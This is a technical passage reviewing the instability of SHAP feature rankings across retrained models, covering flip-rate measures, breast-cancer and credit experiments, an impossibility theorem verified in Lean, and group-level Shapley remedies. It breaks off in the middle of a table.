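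Explanations that use different background data can differ without either being wrong. A popular shortcut replaces the background rows with cluster centres, which makes repeated explanations agree closely. Hwang and colleagues compared explanations of a decision tree with a reference that used the whole training set as background. The top three features differed from the reference in 89% of comparisons with cluster centres, but in only 6% with 100 randomly chosen rows. Agreement between runs is therefore poor evidence that the background suits the question.

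Marginal and conditional SHAP divide credit between redundant features differently, and recomputing them does not remove the difference.

### How researchers measure it

The flip rate has two common definitions. Suppose that 45 of 50 retrained models rank perimeter above area and 5 rank them the other way. The minority share is 5/50, or 10%. The disagreement rate is the share of model pairs that rank the two features differently, which is 45 × 5 out of 1,225, or 18%. Both are about 50% when the models split evenly.

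Caraker and colleagues use both definitions of flip rate in *The Attribution Impossibility*, and they call a pair of features unstable when its flip rate exceeds 10%. With 50 models, the minority share exceeds 10% once six models rank the pair in the opposite order from the rest, but the disagreement rate exceeds it once three do. Counts of unstable pairs based on different definitions are therefore not comparable.

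Spearman correlation compares two whole rankings. If d is the difference between a feature's ranks in the two lists and n is the number of features, then

Spearman correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

If two rankings of 30 features differ only in the order of the top two, the squared rank differences sum to 2 and their Spearman correlation is 0.9996. Even if the top two swapped in every second training run, the average correlation would still round to 1.00.

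Random ordering within groups of features barely lowers the rank correlation, just as it barely lowered the stability scores in the first-mover experiments. For 20 features in four groups of five, where the groups always rank in the same order, the expected correlation is still 0.94.

Caraker and colleagues found similar instability in real text when they trained 50 XGBoost models on newsgroup posts, using up to 1,000 words as features. The average Spearman correlation between models was 0.905, yet the word with the largest attribution was unstable in 60% of the documents. Most of the words were almost uncorrelated, so collinearity is unlikely to be the main reason.

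Top-k overlap compares only the k highest-ranked features in each list. A common version, the Jaccard index, divides the number of features that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. For two top-three lists, it is 1 if they contain the same features, 0.5 if one feature differs, 0.2 if two differ and 0 if all three do. The index ignores order within the lists, so swapping the first and second features leaves it at 1, but swapping the third and fourth lowers it to 0.5.

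Explanations can look most stable when measured by the distance between their SHAP values. Hwang and colleagues explained fixed models repeatedly and found that almost none of the distances between explanations exceeded the typical distance between randomly generated explanations of a similar size. In the same comparisons, the top three features changed up to 49% of the time. The random baseline is lenient, but the two results differ mainly because many features have similar SHAP values, so small changes are enough to reorder them.

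### Breast-cancer data: models against sampling

The Wisconsin breast-cancer dataset has 569 cases and 30 features, which make 435 pairs. Caraker and colleagues counted the unstable pairs under several conditions.

| What varied | Model | Unstable pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Seed, training rows and test cases | 50 XGBoost models | 162 (37%) |
| Seed only | 50 XGBoost models | 102 (23%) |
| Seed, and apparently the data split | 20 neural networks | 380 (87%) |
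| SHAP sampling, 50 background rows | One neural network | 47 (11%) |
| SHAP sampling, 200 background rows | One neural network | 18 (4%) |

The first XGBoost experiment used a different split into training and test data for each seed. The second kept the split fixed and changed only the seed. Caraker and colleagues divide 102 by 162 and conclude that about 63% of the instability comes from the models and the rest from the changing test cases.

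That division is doubtful because a new split changes the training rows as well as the test cases, so part of the remainder also comes from the models. The two counts also seem to use different definitions of the flip rate. The highest rate in the varying-split experiment was 0.500. With 50 models, that is possible for a minority share but not for a disagreement rate, where the nearest possible values are 0.497 and 0.503. The highest rate with the fixed split was 0.51, above the 0.5 maximum for a minority share. If the definitions do differ, the count of 102 uses the looser threshold, and a like-for-like count would be lower.

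The choice of test cases should have little effect on the relative ranking of redundant features. If a new test set contains more extreme radii, it also contains more extreme perimeters, so both importances rise together. A new test set is more likely to reorder unrelated features of similar importance.

The neural-network control is more informative because the networks need Kernel SHAP, so some of their 380 unstable pairs might have come from the estimator. Caraker and colleagues explained one trained network 20 times, each time with a different random set of 50 background rows. Only 47 pairs were unstable, and only 18 with 200 rows. The average flip rate across all pairs was 3% with 50 rows, compared with 28% across the 20 networks.

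Worst perimeter and worst area, the two most tightly linked features, swapped order in 40% of the networks and never in the control. ("Worst" marks the largest values measured in a sample.) A linear model shows why noise from the choice of background rows might barely affect redundant features. For the model x₁ + x₂, a background of K rows shifts the gap between the two SHAP values by an amount with standard deviation √(2(1 − ρ)/K), where ρ is the correlation between the features. With 100 rows, that is 0.14 for uncorrelated features and 0.014 at a correlation of 0.99. The same rows supply both features' averages, so the errors in those averages nearly cancel when the features are highly correlated.

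Caraker and colleagues summarise the result as model instability exceeding sampling noise by about 8 to 1. The ratio compares counts above a threshold, not variances, and the control used a single network, but the gap is too wide for these details to reverse it.

Collinearity cannot explain all 380 unstable pairs, though. In Caraker and colleagues' grouping of the 30 features, about 301 of the 435 pairs lie within a correlated group, so at least about 79 of the unstable pairs join features from different groups.

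XGBoost's rankings were far from random even within the groups. If every pair of features within a group were ordered at random, two models would disagree on about 151 pairs. Any two of the 50 XGBoost models disagreed on an average of 36.6 pairs, or 8% of all pairs.

### Small datasets and large ones

Hwang and colleagues used separate seeds for retraining and explanation. They either trained a model five times and explained every version the same way, or trained it once and explained it five times, each with a different draw of 100 background rows. They did this for five types of model on four datasets and measured the disagreement between each pair of runs.

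Retraining usually caused more disagreement than the explanation runs on the two small datasets, with 392 patients and 988 loan applicants, although some types of model were exceptions. The explanation runs caused more on the two large datasets, with about 45,000 people each.

Sample size may be one reason. In least squares, the spread of the coefficients shrinks with the square root of the number of training rows. The largest training set had more than 100 times as many rows as the smallest, which would cut the spread by a factor of about 11. The noise from using 100 background rows does not depend on the size of the dataset. The comparison cannot confirm this explanation, because the datasets also differ in subject, number of features and class balance, and Hwang and colleagues did not vary collinearity.

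More background rows reduced the disagreement. On one of the large datasets, which records whether borrowers fell seriously behind on their payments, the top three features for a neural network called FT-Transformer differed in 49% of comparisons with 100 background rows and in 19% with 1,600. On the patient data, Kernel SHAP could evaluate all 256 coalitions of the eight features, and the disagreement disappeared once the background included the whole training set.

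The loan applicant data had 16 features, which gives 65,536 possible coalitions, and Kernel SHAP evaluated 1,024 of them. With the full training set as background, 9% to 13% of comparisons for neural networks on this data still differed under most ways of choosing rows. The random choice of coalitions is the likely cause, because the background could no longer vary.

The top-ranked feature can change even without retraining. With 100 random background rows, two explanations of the same FT-Transformer prediction had different top features in 42.9% of comparisons on the borrower data, 4.4% on the loan applicant data and 5.9% on the patient data.

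Hwang and colleagues describe an applicant whom the model gave a 94% chance of being a bad credit risk. Two explanations of this prediction shared none of their top three features. This is an extreme case, since for the median applicant in the same dataset, three features made the top three in at least four of five runs. But high confidence did not guarantee a stable explanation, and on the borrower data, confident predictions sometimes had less stable rankings than uncertain ones.

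Conditional SHAP has sampling error too. When Hwang and colleagues repeated a conditional estimate for one FT-Transformer on the patient data, the leading feature changed at least once in five runs for 10.1% of patients, compared with 13.9% for marginal SHAP. An analyst can reduce the sampling error in both methods by using more computing time on the same model, but this does not reduce the differences between retrained models.

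### Which pairs flip

High correlation alone does not make the ranking of two features unstable. The table shows results from Caraker and colleagues' experiments with XGBoost. The credit data in the last two rows are simulated.

| Pair of features | Correlation | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Worst perimeter, worst area | 0.98 | 48% |
| Mean concavity, mean concave points | 0.96 | 42% |
| Worst radius, worst perimeter | 0.99 | 36% |
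| Mean radius, mean perimeter | 0.99 | 28% |
| Mean area, mean concave points | 0.82 | 2% |
| Income, debt-to-income ratio | 0.99 | 8% |
| Income, credit score | 0.98 | 0% |

Two numbers explain most of this variation. One is the importance gap, the difference between the two features' average importance over many retrained models. The other is the spread, which is the standard deviation of that difference from model to model. A model reverses the usual order when its own difference has the opposite sign to the average. If the differences follow a normal distribution, then

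flip rate ≈ Φ(−gap / spread),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The flip rate here is the minority share. It is 50% when the gap is zero, 31% when the gap is half the spread, 16% when they are equal and 2% when the gap is twice the spread.

Correlation widens the spread of the estimated gap between coefficients. Suppose the true coefficients in the least-squares example with 400 training cases are instead 1.2 and 0.8. The true gap is 0.4 whatever the correlation, but the spread is 0.07 for uncorrelated features, 0.22 at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.71 at 0.99. The flip rate therefore rises from practically zero to 4% and then 29%. If the true coefficients were equal, the flip rate would be 50% at every correlation, even for uncorrelated features. A 50% flip rate therefore shows that two features have nearly equal average importance, but not that they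 are redundant.

The average importances of worst perimeter and worst area were 0.940 and 0.901. A minority share of 48% would imply a spread of roughly 0.8, which is about 20 times the gap between them and nearly as large as the importances. This estimate is rough because 50 models are too few to distinguish 48% from, say, 40%.

Caraker and colleagues checked the formula on 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets.

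| Gap divided by spread | Pairs | Observed flip rate | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 674 | 18.0% | 40.1% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 261 | 22.9% | 22.7% |
| 1 to 1.28 | 99 | 15.1% | 12.7% |
| 1.28 to 1.96 | 63 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 1.96 to 3 | 115 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 3 or more | 113 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The predicted and observed flip rates agree closely except in the top row, which contains half of the pairs. A ratio between 0 and 0.5 should give a flip rate of at least 31%, but the observed rate is 18%, lower than in the row below. The cause could be features that the models barely use. If no tree in a model splits on either feature, both importances are zero and there is no order to reverse, but a few models that do use one of them can still create a large spread.

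Caraker and colleagues call the formula conservative because it errs toward too many warnings. That is fair for a warning tool, but it means the formula overstates how often the closest pairs flip. They appear to have computed the ratios and the flip rates from the same models. If so, the table tests whether the differences are roughly normal, not whether a few training runs can predict the results of later ones.

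Anything that leaves the model with less information about the target should widen the spread. In simulated data with two groups of five features and a correlation of 0.8, Caraker and colleagues found that 7 of the 20 within-group feature pairs were unstable when the two outcomes were equally common, and all 20 were unstable when one outcome was five times as common as the other. In a similar simulation with a correlation of 0.9, deleting 10% of the values at random raised the number of unstable pairs from 12 to 20.

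By contrast, Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs in the Lending Club data, which cover 32,581 loans. The borrower's age has a correlation of 0.86 with the length of their credit history, the loan amount has a correlation of 0.58 with the share of income it represents, and the interest rate has a correlation of 0.50 with a past default. Age was about three times as important as credit history, and every gap in importance was more than 36 times its standard error, which is the spread divided by the square root of the number of models. If they trained 50 models, as in the breast-cancer experiments, each gap was more than five times the spread, and with fewer models the ratio would be even larger. But only the first pair is strongly correlated, so the other two are easy tests.

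The rate at which global rankings flip does not set a minimum for how often individual explanations change. Caraker and colleagues argue that individual explanations must be at least as unstable, on average, because averaging over cases reduces the spread but leaves the gap between features unchanged. However, the gap for one patient can differ from the global gap. If one feature matters only for half of the patients and another only for the other half, their global order can flip while every patient's most important feature stays the same. Individual explanations can still be unstable, as in Caraker and colleagues' simulated loan refusals.

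### The survey of 77 datasets

To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets, most of them from a benchmark collection for classification algorithms. For each dataset, they trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds, using row and column sampling. They counted a dataset as unstable if at least one pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5 had a minority share above 10%, meaning that at least 3 of the 20 models ranked the two features in the opposite order from the rest.

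Of the 77 datasets, 71 had at least one correlated pair of features, and 52 (68%) had at least one unstable pair. Unstable pairs appeared in 35% of datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% of those with 20 or more.

The 68% is the share of datasets with at least one unstable pair of features, anywhere in the ranking. Caraker and colleagues describe it in the introduction as the share in which the most important feature changes, which the survey did not measure. In their example from the German Credit data, the applicant's type of job and whether they own a telephone swapped order in 2 of 5 models. Neither is among the four leading features they list, so a bank that reports only the top of the ranking would not notice the change.

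The rule is also more likely to count large datasets as unstable, because they have more pairs that could fail. By Caraker and colleagues' calculation, a pair that truly reverses in only 5% of models has a 7.5% chance of reversing in at least three of 20 models. A dataset with ten such pairs, if they were independent, would have a 54% chance of counting as unstable even though none of its pairs was above the threshold. Some of the jump from 35% to 93% could come from this effect.

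Caraker and colleagues argue that 68% is a conservative lower bound, citing the survey's low statistical power. They put the chance of detecting a flip rate of 10% at 32% in some places and about 60% in others. According to their appendix, the 32% figure is right and the 60% figure is for a flip rate of 15%. Both figures apply to a single pair. A dataset with many unstable pairs would almost certainly be caught through at least one of them, so low power for each pair does not imply that the survey missed many datasets. They also estimate that the true share is 75% to 85%, but give no derivation.

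The survey's most serious gap is that it doesn't compare correlated pairs of features with uncorrelated ones. Features of nearly equal importance change places in the ranking whether or not they are correlated, so the survey can't show how many of the 52 datasets are unstable because of collinearity. Two of Caraker and colleagues' other experiments do make this comparison, with opposite results. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9 inside each group, pairs within a group flipped in 48% of comparisons and pairs from different groups in fewer than 2%. In a simulation with features derived from five time series, such as rolling averages, the average flip rate was 9.2% for features from the same series and 13.9% for features from unrelated ones.

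These results are compatible. In the grouped simulation, the groups differed enough in importance that noise could not reorder them, so which pairs flipped depended on correlation. In the time-series simulation, many unrelated features probably had similar importance. Real datasets contain both situations, and the survey's results combine them.

The number of unstable datasets did not depend much on the model's settings. On eight of the datasets, Caraker and colleagues tried three combinations of tree depth, number of trees and learning rate, and found instability in five, four and six of them. Four datasets were unstable under all three. The survey kept the data fixed for each dataset, so it did not capture the variation that new training rows would add. Unstable pairs of correlated features therefore seem common in benchmark data, but the share of datasets in which collinearity changes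 a ranking's main message is unknown.

### Rankings that stayed put

In the survey, 19 of the 71 datasets with correlated features had no unstable pair among those features. Published studies also sometimes report stable rankings. Yin, Lu and Mei (2026), in *Explainable deep learning for healthcare workforce attrition*, trained a small neural network to predict which hospital employees would leave, using 1,676 synthetic records with 40 features. They repeated the analysis with 20 seeds and compared the order of the top 20 features between every two runs. The average Spearman correlation was 0.94, and all 20 runs had the same seven features at the top.

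The rank correlation of 0.94 is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because it is also the value expected when 20 features fall into four groups of five and the order within each group is random. The agreement on the top seven features is better evidence, because it rules out large changes at the top of the list.

It is also unclear whether Yin and colleagues retrained the networks from scratch. They describe each network as reinitialized, which would mean it started from new random weights, but also as trained for 20 epochs (passes through the data) from the checkpoint saved by early stopping. If they used the checkpoint, all 20 networks started with the same weights, and so with the same division of credit between correlated features. Training corrected such a division very slowly in the linear example, so 20 more epochs could leave most of it in place. The experiment would then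 mainly measure how far a finished model drifts with more training, plus the effect of the new background rows drawn for each run.

Other comparisons by Yin and colleagues avoid this problem. They trained the network separately with different ways of correcting for the small number of leavers, and the rank correlation between any two versions was at least 0.91. It was at least 0.85 between the network, a logistic regression, a random forest and a gradient-boosting model.

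This stability is unsurprising. Working overtime had an average importance of 1.77, almost twice the 0.90 of the next feature, satisfaction with the work environment. Of the seven leading features, only age and being single belonged to the clusters that Yin and colleagues identified as having correlations above 0.6. The correlated features that could have changed places, such as total working years and years at the company, ranked lower.

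## Can any ranking be faithful, stable and complete?

Some rankings stay the same after retraining, but redundant features of similar importance often swap places. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker and colleagues argue that a better ranking method could not prevent this. They prove that if some models rank one feature above another and other models do the reverse, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof is only a few lines long, so the result depends mostly on the definitions and on the assumption that the models disagree.

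### The definitions and the proof

Write φⱼ(f) for the global importance of feature j in model f. The three properties are:

- Faithful: the ranking places j above k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f).
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that training could produce.
- Complete: for every pair of features, the ranking places one above the other. (Some authors also use "completeness" for SHAP's efficiency property, which is unrelated.)

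The assumption is that, for any two features j and k in a correlated group, j is more important than k in some model f and less important in another model f′. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property.

Suppose a ranking has all three properties. Because it is complete, it orders j and k, say with j on top. Because it is stable, it keeps that order for f′. But k is more important in f′, so a faithful ranking must put k on top, which is a contradiction.

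The last step relies on a rule that a ranking cannot place each of two features above the other, which appears in a footnote but not in the definitions. With this rule, the contradiction follows without completeness. Faithfulness to f requires j above k, faithfulness to f′ requires k above j, and a stable ranking would have to do both. A tie does not help, because the definition requires j to be placed above k whenever j has more importance. Under the definition as printed, a ranking therefore cannot be both faithful and stable even if it is incomplete, contrary to the paper's slogan, "pick two".

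All three properties matter under a weaker definition, under which a ranking is faithful if it never places a feature above one that is more important in the model. This definition allows ties, and Caraker and colleagues use it when they count how often a ranking contradicts a model. It makes any two of the properties compatible, though a ranking that has both can be useless. Alphabetical order is stable and complete, and a list that ties every feature is faithful and stable.

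Some questions don't allow a tie, such as whether a feature's SHAP value is positive or negative. For these, Caraker and colleagues include a "bilemma" in their proof repository, in which faithfulness and stability conflict even if completeness is not required.

### Where the disagreeing models come from

As shown earlier, swapping the roles of two symmetric features in a model reverses their importance order without changing the model's expected error. This proves that a class of models contains both orders, but not that training ever produces both.

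For that, the training procedure must be symmetric too, meaning that if two columns of the data are swapped, each model becomes as likely as the version of it with those two features swapped was before. Random tie-breaking satisfies this, but a rule that always takes the first of two tied columns does not. If the data distribution is also symmetric in j and k, so that swapping their columns doesn't change the probability of any dataset, then j and k are equally likely to come out ahead. If exact ties never occur, each probability is one half.

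Exact ties occur, for example, when a lasso sets both coefficients to zero or a boosted model never splits on either feature. If a tie has probability t, each order has probability (1 − t)/2, so the assumption still holds unless training always produces a tie.

Caraker and colleagues go too far when they call the Rashomon property inevitable for any data source with positive correlation. Their proof works only if the two features play symmetric roles. If two features have a correlation of 0.3, but one has a strong effect and the other has none, almost every well-trained model will rank the first feature higher.

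Reversals don't require correlation either, since independent features with equal effects also have a flip rate of 50%. In the repository, Caraker and colleagues change "under collinearity" in the paper's subtitle to "under symmetry", which fits the argument better.

Collinearity makes the disagreements larger, as the earlier two-feature example showed. It also means that features with unequal effects can swap ranks. If the true coefficients are 1.2 and 0.8, a linear model that gives both features a coefficient of 1 has an extra error of 0.08 when the features are uncorrelated, but only 0.0008 when their correlation is 0.99. The lowest possible error is 1, so at the higher correlation, the models within any margin above 0.08% of that minimum include some that rank the features in each order.

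### What Lean checked

The Lean proof assistant has a small core program, the kernel, that checks every step of a proof, whoever wrote it. Slides from Lean (2026) list several independently written kernels, which can expose each other's bugs. AI agents wrote most of the 305 theorems in the paper's Lean files in one session, and the kernel checked them, so there is little reason to doubt that the conclusion follows from the premises written in Lean. The central theorem takes the Rashomon property as a premise and uses none of the paper's other assumptions about training.

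The kernel does not check whether the premises are true of XGBoost, or whether the Lean statement means the same as the English one. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) treats comparing the two statements as a separate audit, in which every condition in the Lean version must match one in the paper, and vice versa. The match is imperfect here because one Lean version strengthens faithfulness to "if and only if" and another adds the rule from the footnote. In both, the contradiction follows without completeness.

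The numerical results need more assumptions. Caraker and colleagues list 16 axioms, which are statements assumed without proof in Lean, and the repository reduces these to six. Contradictory axioms would make any statement provable. An early draft had this flaw because it assumed that each feature leads equally often in every collection of models, which is false for a collection of identical models. After the repair, Caraker and colleagues constructed a toy case with four features and four models that satisfies the paper's axioms about models, which shows that these axioms are consistent. Real boosted trees can still violate them, as the measured importance ratios did.

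### What the theorem adds

When two models rank features differently, no single ranking can agree with both, so the conflict between stability and faithfulness to every model follows almost immediately. Caraker and colleagues concede this in an appendix that compares their result with Arrow's theorem of 1951, where they call the general version of their result "a one-line observation, not a theorem". Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining voters' rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, even though the rule can use every ballot. A stable feature ranking, by contrast, cannot depend on the model at all.

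Any stable and complete ranking of two symmetric features contradicts half of the models. When the features are roughly symmetric, the best fixed order contradicts only the minority of models that rank them the other way. For example, the theorem still applies to a pair whose order reverses in 2% of models, but the best fixed order is right for the other 98%.

For larger groups of symmetric features, Caraker and colleagues claim that a fixed ranking has a negative expected rank correlation with the model's ranking, −1/(m − 1) for m features. The correct value is zero. With three features, the six equally likely orders have correlations of 1, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −1 with any fixed order, which average zero. A fixed ranking of such a group is therefore no better or worse than chance on average.

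The proof does not rely on Shapley values, so switching to another importance score, including conditional SHAP, cannot by itself avoid the conflict. On the breast-cancer data, Caraker and colleagues found that 180 of 435 pairs were unstable with TreeSHAP and 396 with permutation importance, which measures how much a model's error grows when one feature is shuffled. They stress that 175 of the 180 were unstable under both methods, but about 164 would overlap by chance because 91% of all pairs are unstable under permutation importance. The correlation of 0.46 between the two sets of flip rates is better evidence that the same pairs tend to be unstable under both methods.

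### When it does not bind

If training is deterministic and the data and settings stay the same, there is only one model, and its own ranking is faithful, stable and complete, barring exact ties. This is a weak kind of stability, because fixing the random seed or always breaking ties in favour of the leftmost column produces the same list every time without giving a reason to trust the order.

A large difference in importance between two features is a better way to avoid the conflict, because nearly all the models then rank them in the same order. Caraker and colleagues varied the difference between two features' true coefficients and measured how often pairs of models ranked the features differently.

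| Correlation | No difference | Difference of 0.2 | Difference of 0.5 | Difference of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 52% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 48% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 50% | 44% | 27% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 48% |

The percentages match what 20 models per setting would give, so 19% means that two of the 20 models reversed the order, and 27% means that three did. The row for 0.90 is doubtful because it conflicts with the finer experiment described earlier. In the rest of the table, a modest difference between the coefficients is enough to fix the order at a correlation of 0.5, but at 0.99 even a difference of 1.0 leaves the order close to random. If the coefficients averaged 1, as in the finer experiment, a difference of 1.0 means coefficients of 1.5 and 0.5.

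### Are there only two families of methods?

Caraker and colleagues also claim that every possible method falls into one of two families. Family A ranks features from a single model and is faithful and complete but unstable. Family B averages importance over many models, which makes it stable, and reports ties between symmetric features.

The proof applies only to methods that turn the models' importances into one definite ranking. Caraker and colleagues note in the proof that it doesn't cover confidence intervals, probabilistic rankings or sets of answers. Alphabetical order is a definite ranking, but it belongs to neither family because it is perfectly stable and has no ties. They set such methods aside as suboptimal, so the proof shows at most that the methods worth using fall into two families.

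Caraker and colleagues assign one method in their comparison to family A, which they define as unstable and complete, but they describe the method as stable and incomplete. It orders two features only when the confidence intervals of their importances do not overlap, and in a simulation it ordered about 22 of 40 pairs.

Averaging does not fit neatly into family B either. The proof that symmetric features tie requires each feature in a group to lead in the same number of models. This is impossible with two features and the recommended 25 models, because 25 is odd. In practice the averages differ slightly, and in the same simulation averaging ordered all 40 pairs. An analyst who wants ties must decide how small a difference counts as a tie, and that choice determines how many pairs remain ordered.

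A report could instead give, for each pair of features, the percentage of retrained models that rank one above the other, such as perimeter above area in 52% of models. These percentages change little if someone repeats the exercise with enough models, and they contradict no individual model because they describe the whole collection. This report gives up the single ordered list, the only format the theorem restricts.

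*Position* (2026), a paper on scientific discovery, gives a general reason for changing the format. Suppose a rule must report one of two explanations that are compatible with the same data. Because the data look the same whichever is true, the rule's probability of reporting each explanation doesn't depend on which is true. The two probabilities add up to at most 1, so for at least one of the explanations, the rule has at least a one-half chance of error when that explanation is true. The paper recommends reporting the set of compatible explanations, along with a test that would narrow it.

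### Describing one model

Whether a changed ranking is a fault depends on what it is supposed to describe. Caraker and colleagues distinguish between explaining a particular model and explaining what a class of models tends to learn. They say a published single-model ranking is "not wrong" but is impossible to replicate.

If the aim is to describe one model in use, there is a good case that instability is not a defect. A retrained model is a different model, and if it relies on perimeter where the old one relied on radius, an unchanged ranking would be false. Chen and colleagues note that loan applicants ultimately want to know why the model made its prediction. The other models that training might have produced played no part in that prediction.

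Averaging explanations over models can mislead people who maintain a single model. Suppose the deployed model has a coefficient of 0 on radius and 2 on perimeter, both in standard units, and a faulty scanner reports perimeters 0.5 too high. Every prediction rises by 1. An explanation averaged over many models would give each feature a coefficient of about 1, so an engineer relying on it would expect a rise of 0.5. Caraker and colleagues themselves recommend reporting a deployed model's own SHAP values when debugging it, with a warning about instability.

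### Learning about the world

A researcher who wants to know whether radius or perimeter matters for malignancy isn't specifically interested in the model that training happened to return. If a second training run would have supported the opposite conclusion, the first run gave no good reason to believe its conclusion. The problem extends to any action based on the explanation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that anything arbitrary in the attribution carries over to model edits and to recommendations about what a person should change.

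*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) strengthens the case with a thought experiment that requires no retraining. Two models both match a phenomenon on every input, but the internal structure of one mirrors the phenomenon, while the other reaches the same outputs in a different way. A scientist has one of these models and a perfectly faithful explanation of it, but cannot tell which of the two it is. Accuracy and faithfulness together therefore do not justify a belief about the phenomenon.

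The same reasoning shows that stability is not enough. Suppose that a tumour's true radius drives the outcome, but a clinic measures perimeter more precisely than radius. On a scale where the true radius has a variance of 1, the measurement errors have variances of 0.10 for radius and 0.01 for perimeter. The best linear model weights each measurement in inverse proportion to its error variance, so perimeter gets ten times the weight of radius. With a few hundred cases, nearly every retrained model would rank perimeter first. The ranking would be faithful, complete and almost perfectly stable, but a reader who took it as evidence about causes would choose the wrong feature.

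Averaging attributions over retrained models shows how a training procedure typically distributes credit. If only one of two exact duplicates affects the outcome, a random forest that breaks ties at random will on average give each of them half the credit. This describes the forest accurately but misrepresents the cause of the outcome. For someone studying the outcome rather than the model, a ranking that changes on retraining is a sign that the data are not enough to determine which features matter, and finding out may require new measurements or an experiment.

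### Earlier limits on attribution

Earlier impossibility results concern a single fixed model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers methods that, like SHAP, are linear and complete, meaning that the attributions sum to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. It proves that, for a rich enough class of models, a feature's attribution can be compatible with any behaviour of the model near the case being explained. For example, two risk models could both give a patient's radius a SHAP value of +1, even though a slightly larger radius would raise the risk in one and lower it in the other. A user who has only the attribution can do no better than chance at guessing the direction.

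SHAP is both complete and linear, so Caraker and colleagues are wrong to summarise this result as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist. The theorem limits what a user can infer from attributions that have both.

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva compare Shapley values with a definition of relevance taken from logic. A feature is relevant to a prediction if its value belongs to some minimal set of feature values that guarantees the output. For example, suppose a model has two independent on-off inputs, A and B, each on half the time, and returns 0 when A is off and B is on, and 1 otherwise. When both are on, the output is 1, and A being on is enough to guarantee it. B is therefore irrelevant in the logical sense, but the SHAP values are +0.375 for A and −0.125 for B. B's SHAP value is not zero because, when A is unknown, learning that B is on lowers the expected output.

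Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, argues that Shapley values do not deserve trust if they can rank features inadequately. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) computes exact values from truth tables, so sampling error cannot explain the inadequate rankings. The argument is stronger for someone who wants to know which inputs determine a decision than for someone who wants to know how each input shifts the average prediction, which is what SHAP measures.

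*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) comes closer to the problem of redundant features. It proves that attributions to individual features cannot represent some very simple functions involving a single group of correlated features, and it also proves a positive result for attributions to whole groups.

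## Grouping, removing and shrinking redundant features

An analyst can report the combined contribution of correlated features such as radius and perimeter even when the credit for a prediction cannot be reliably divided between them. The analyst can also avoid the problem by changing the model, either by dropping one of the features or by penalising uneven coefficients. Unlike averaging explanations over many models, these remedies leave a single model to explain.

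### Shapley values for whole groups

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, treat each group of features as one player. With g groups, the value of group G is

φ_G = Σ [ |T|! (g − |T| − 1)! / g! ] × [ v(T ∪ G) − v(T) ],

where T runs over every set of other groups, and |T| counts groups instead of features. The Shapley properties carry over, so the group values add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. The sum is also far shorter. With 50 features, each Shapley value needs 2⁴⁹ marginal contributions, but with five groups it needs 16.

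SHAP treats the features in a group as known or unknown together. Marginal SHAP then takes radius and perimeter either both from the patient or both from the same background row, so it never combines a radius of 20 millimetres with a perimeter of 65. The invented rule described earlier, which applied only to impossible tumours, would add nothing to the group's value. Marginal SHAP can still create impossible combinations of features from different groups.

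In the two-feature example, the group's value for a case is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = (w₁ + w₂)(x₁ + x₂)/2 + (w₁ − w₂)(x₁ − x₂)/2.

The group's SHAP value depends little on the unstable difference between the coefficients, because that difference is multiplied by x₁ − x₂, which is almost always small. Across training samples of 400 cases, the group's value for a typical case varies by about 0.07, while the value of x₁ alone varies by about 0.35. The group is exactly as stable as the prediction because these two features are the whole model. When the independent third feature from the earlier comparison is added, the group ranks first in practically every sample, since its importance is equivalent to a coefficient of 2 and the third feature's coefficient is 1.5.

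The SHAP values of a group's features often add up to the SHAP value of the group treated as a single feature. With marginal SHAP, this holds whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, as every linear model is. Jullum and colleagues prove the same for conditional SHAP if the groups are also independent of one another.

When features interact, the sum of the members' separate SHAP values can differ from the value of the group. In the earlier model that requires two positive tests, A and B, the conditional values of B and its duplicate C add up to 0.333, while A gets 0.417. Treating B and C as one group gives A and the group 0.375 each, the same values A and B had without the duplicate.

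Jullum and colleagues compared the two totals, one from adding up the Shapley values of a group's features and one from treating the group as a single player, on ten simulated features. The gap generally grew with the correlation between groups. They also report a large gap for independent features when pairs of features in different groups interacted non-linearly, but that gap is probably sampling error in their estimates. When features are independent, the credit for an interaction between two features is split equally, whether between the features or between their groups, so the totals must agree. The totals can differ for independent features when three of them interact. If a model multiplies three independent features with mean 0, and two of them form a group, the pair gets two thirds of the credit when its features' values are added and half when it is treated as one player.

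### Dividing the group's credit

Owen values divide a group's Shapley value among its members. They average over only the orders of arrival in which each group's members arrive consecutively. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) gives Guillermo Owen's equivalent two-step definition, in which a player's value is its Shapley share of its group's Shapley value. In the example with the tests, B and C would each get 0.1875 under conditional SHAP.

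The SHAP library's PartitionExplainer computes Owen values through a hierarchy that splits the features into two clusters, then each cluster into two, down to single features. With a balanced hierarchy, the number of model runs grows with the square of the number of features instead of doubling with each added feature. According to the library's documentation, a cluster of correlated features always gets the credit it would have had as a single unit.

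That guarantee does not cover how credit is split within the cluster. According to the documentation, Owen values equal ordinary Shapley values for linear models, so the models (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5) still produce opposite rankings. An analyst who uses Owen values to deal with collinearity should report the cluster totals rather than the bars for single features.

### Adding before taking absolute values

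To calculate a group's global importance, the analyst adds the members' signed SHAP values for each case, takes the absolute value of each sum, and then averages across cases. The table shows the effect of taking absolute values before adding. Its unit is the importance of a feature with a coefficient of 1.

| Coefficients | Importance of x₁ and x₂ | Absolute values first, then added | Signed values added first |
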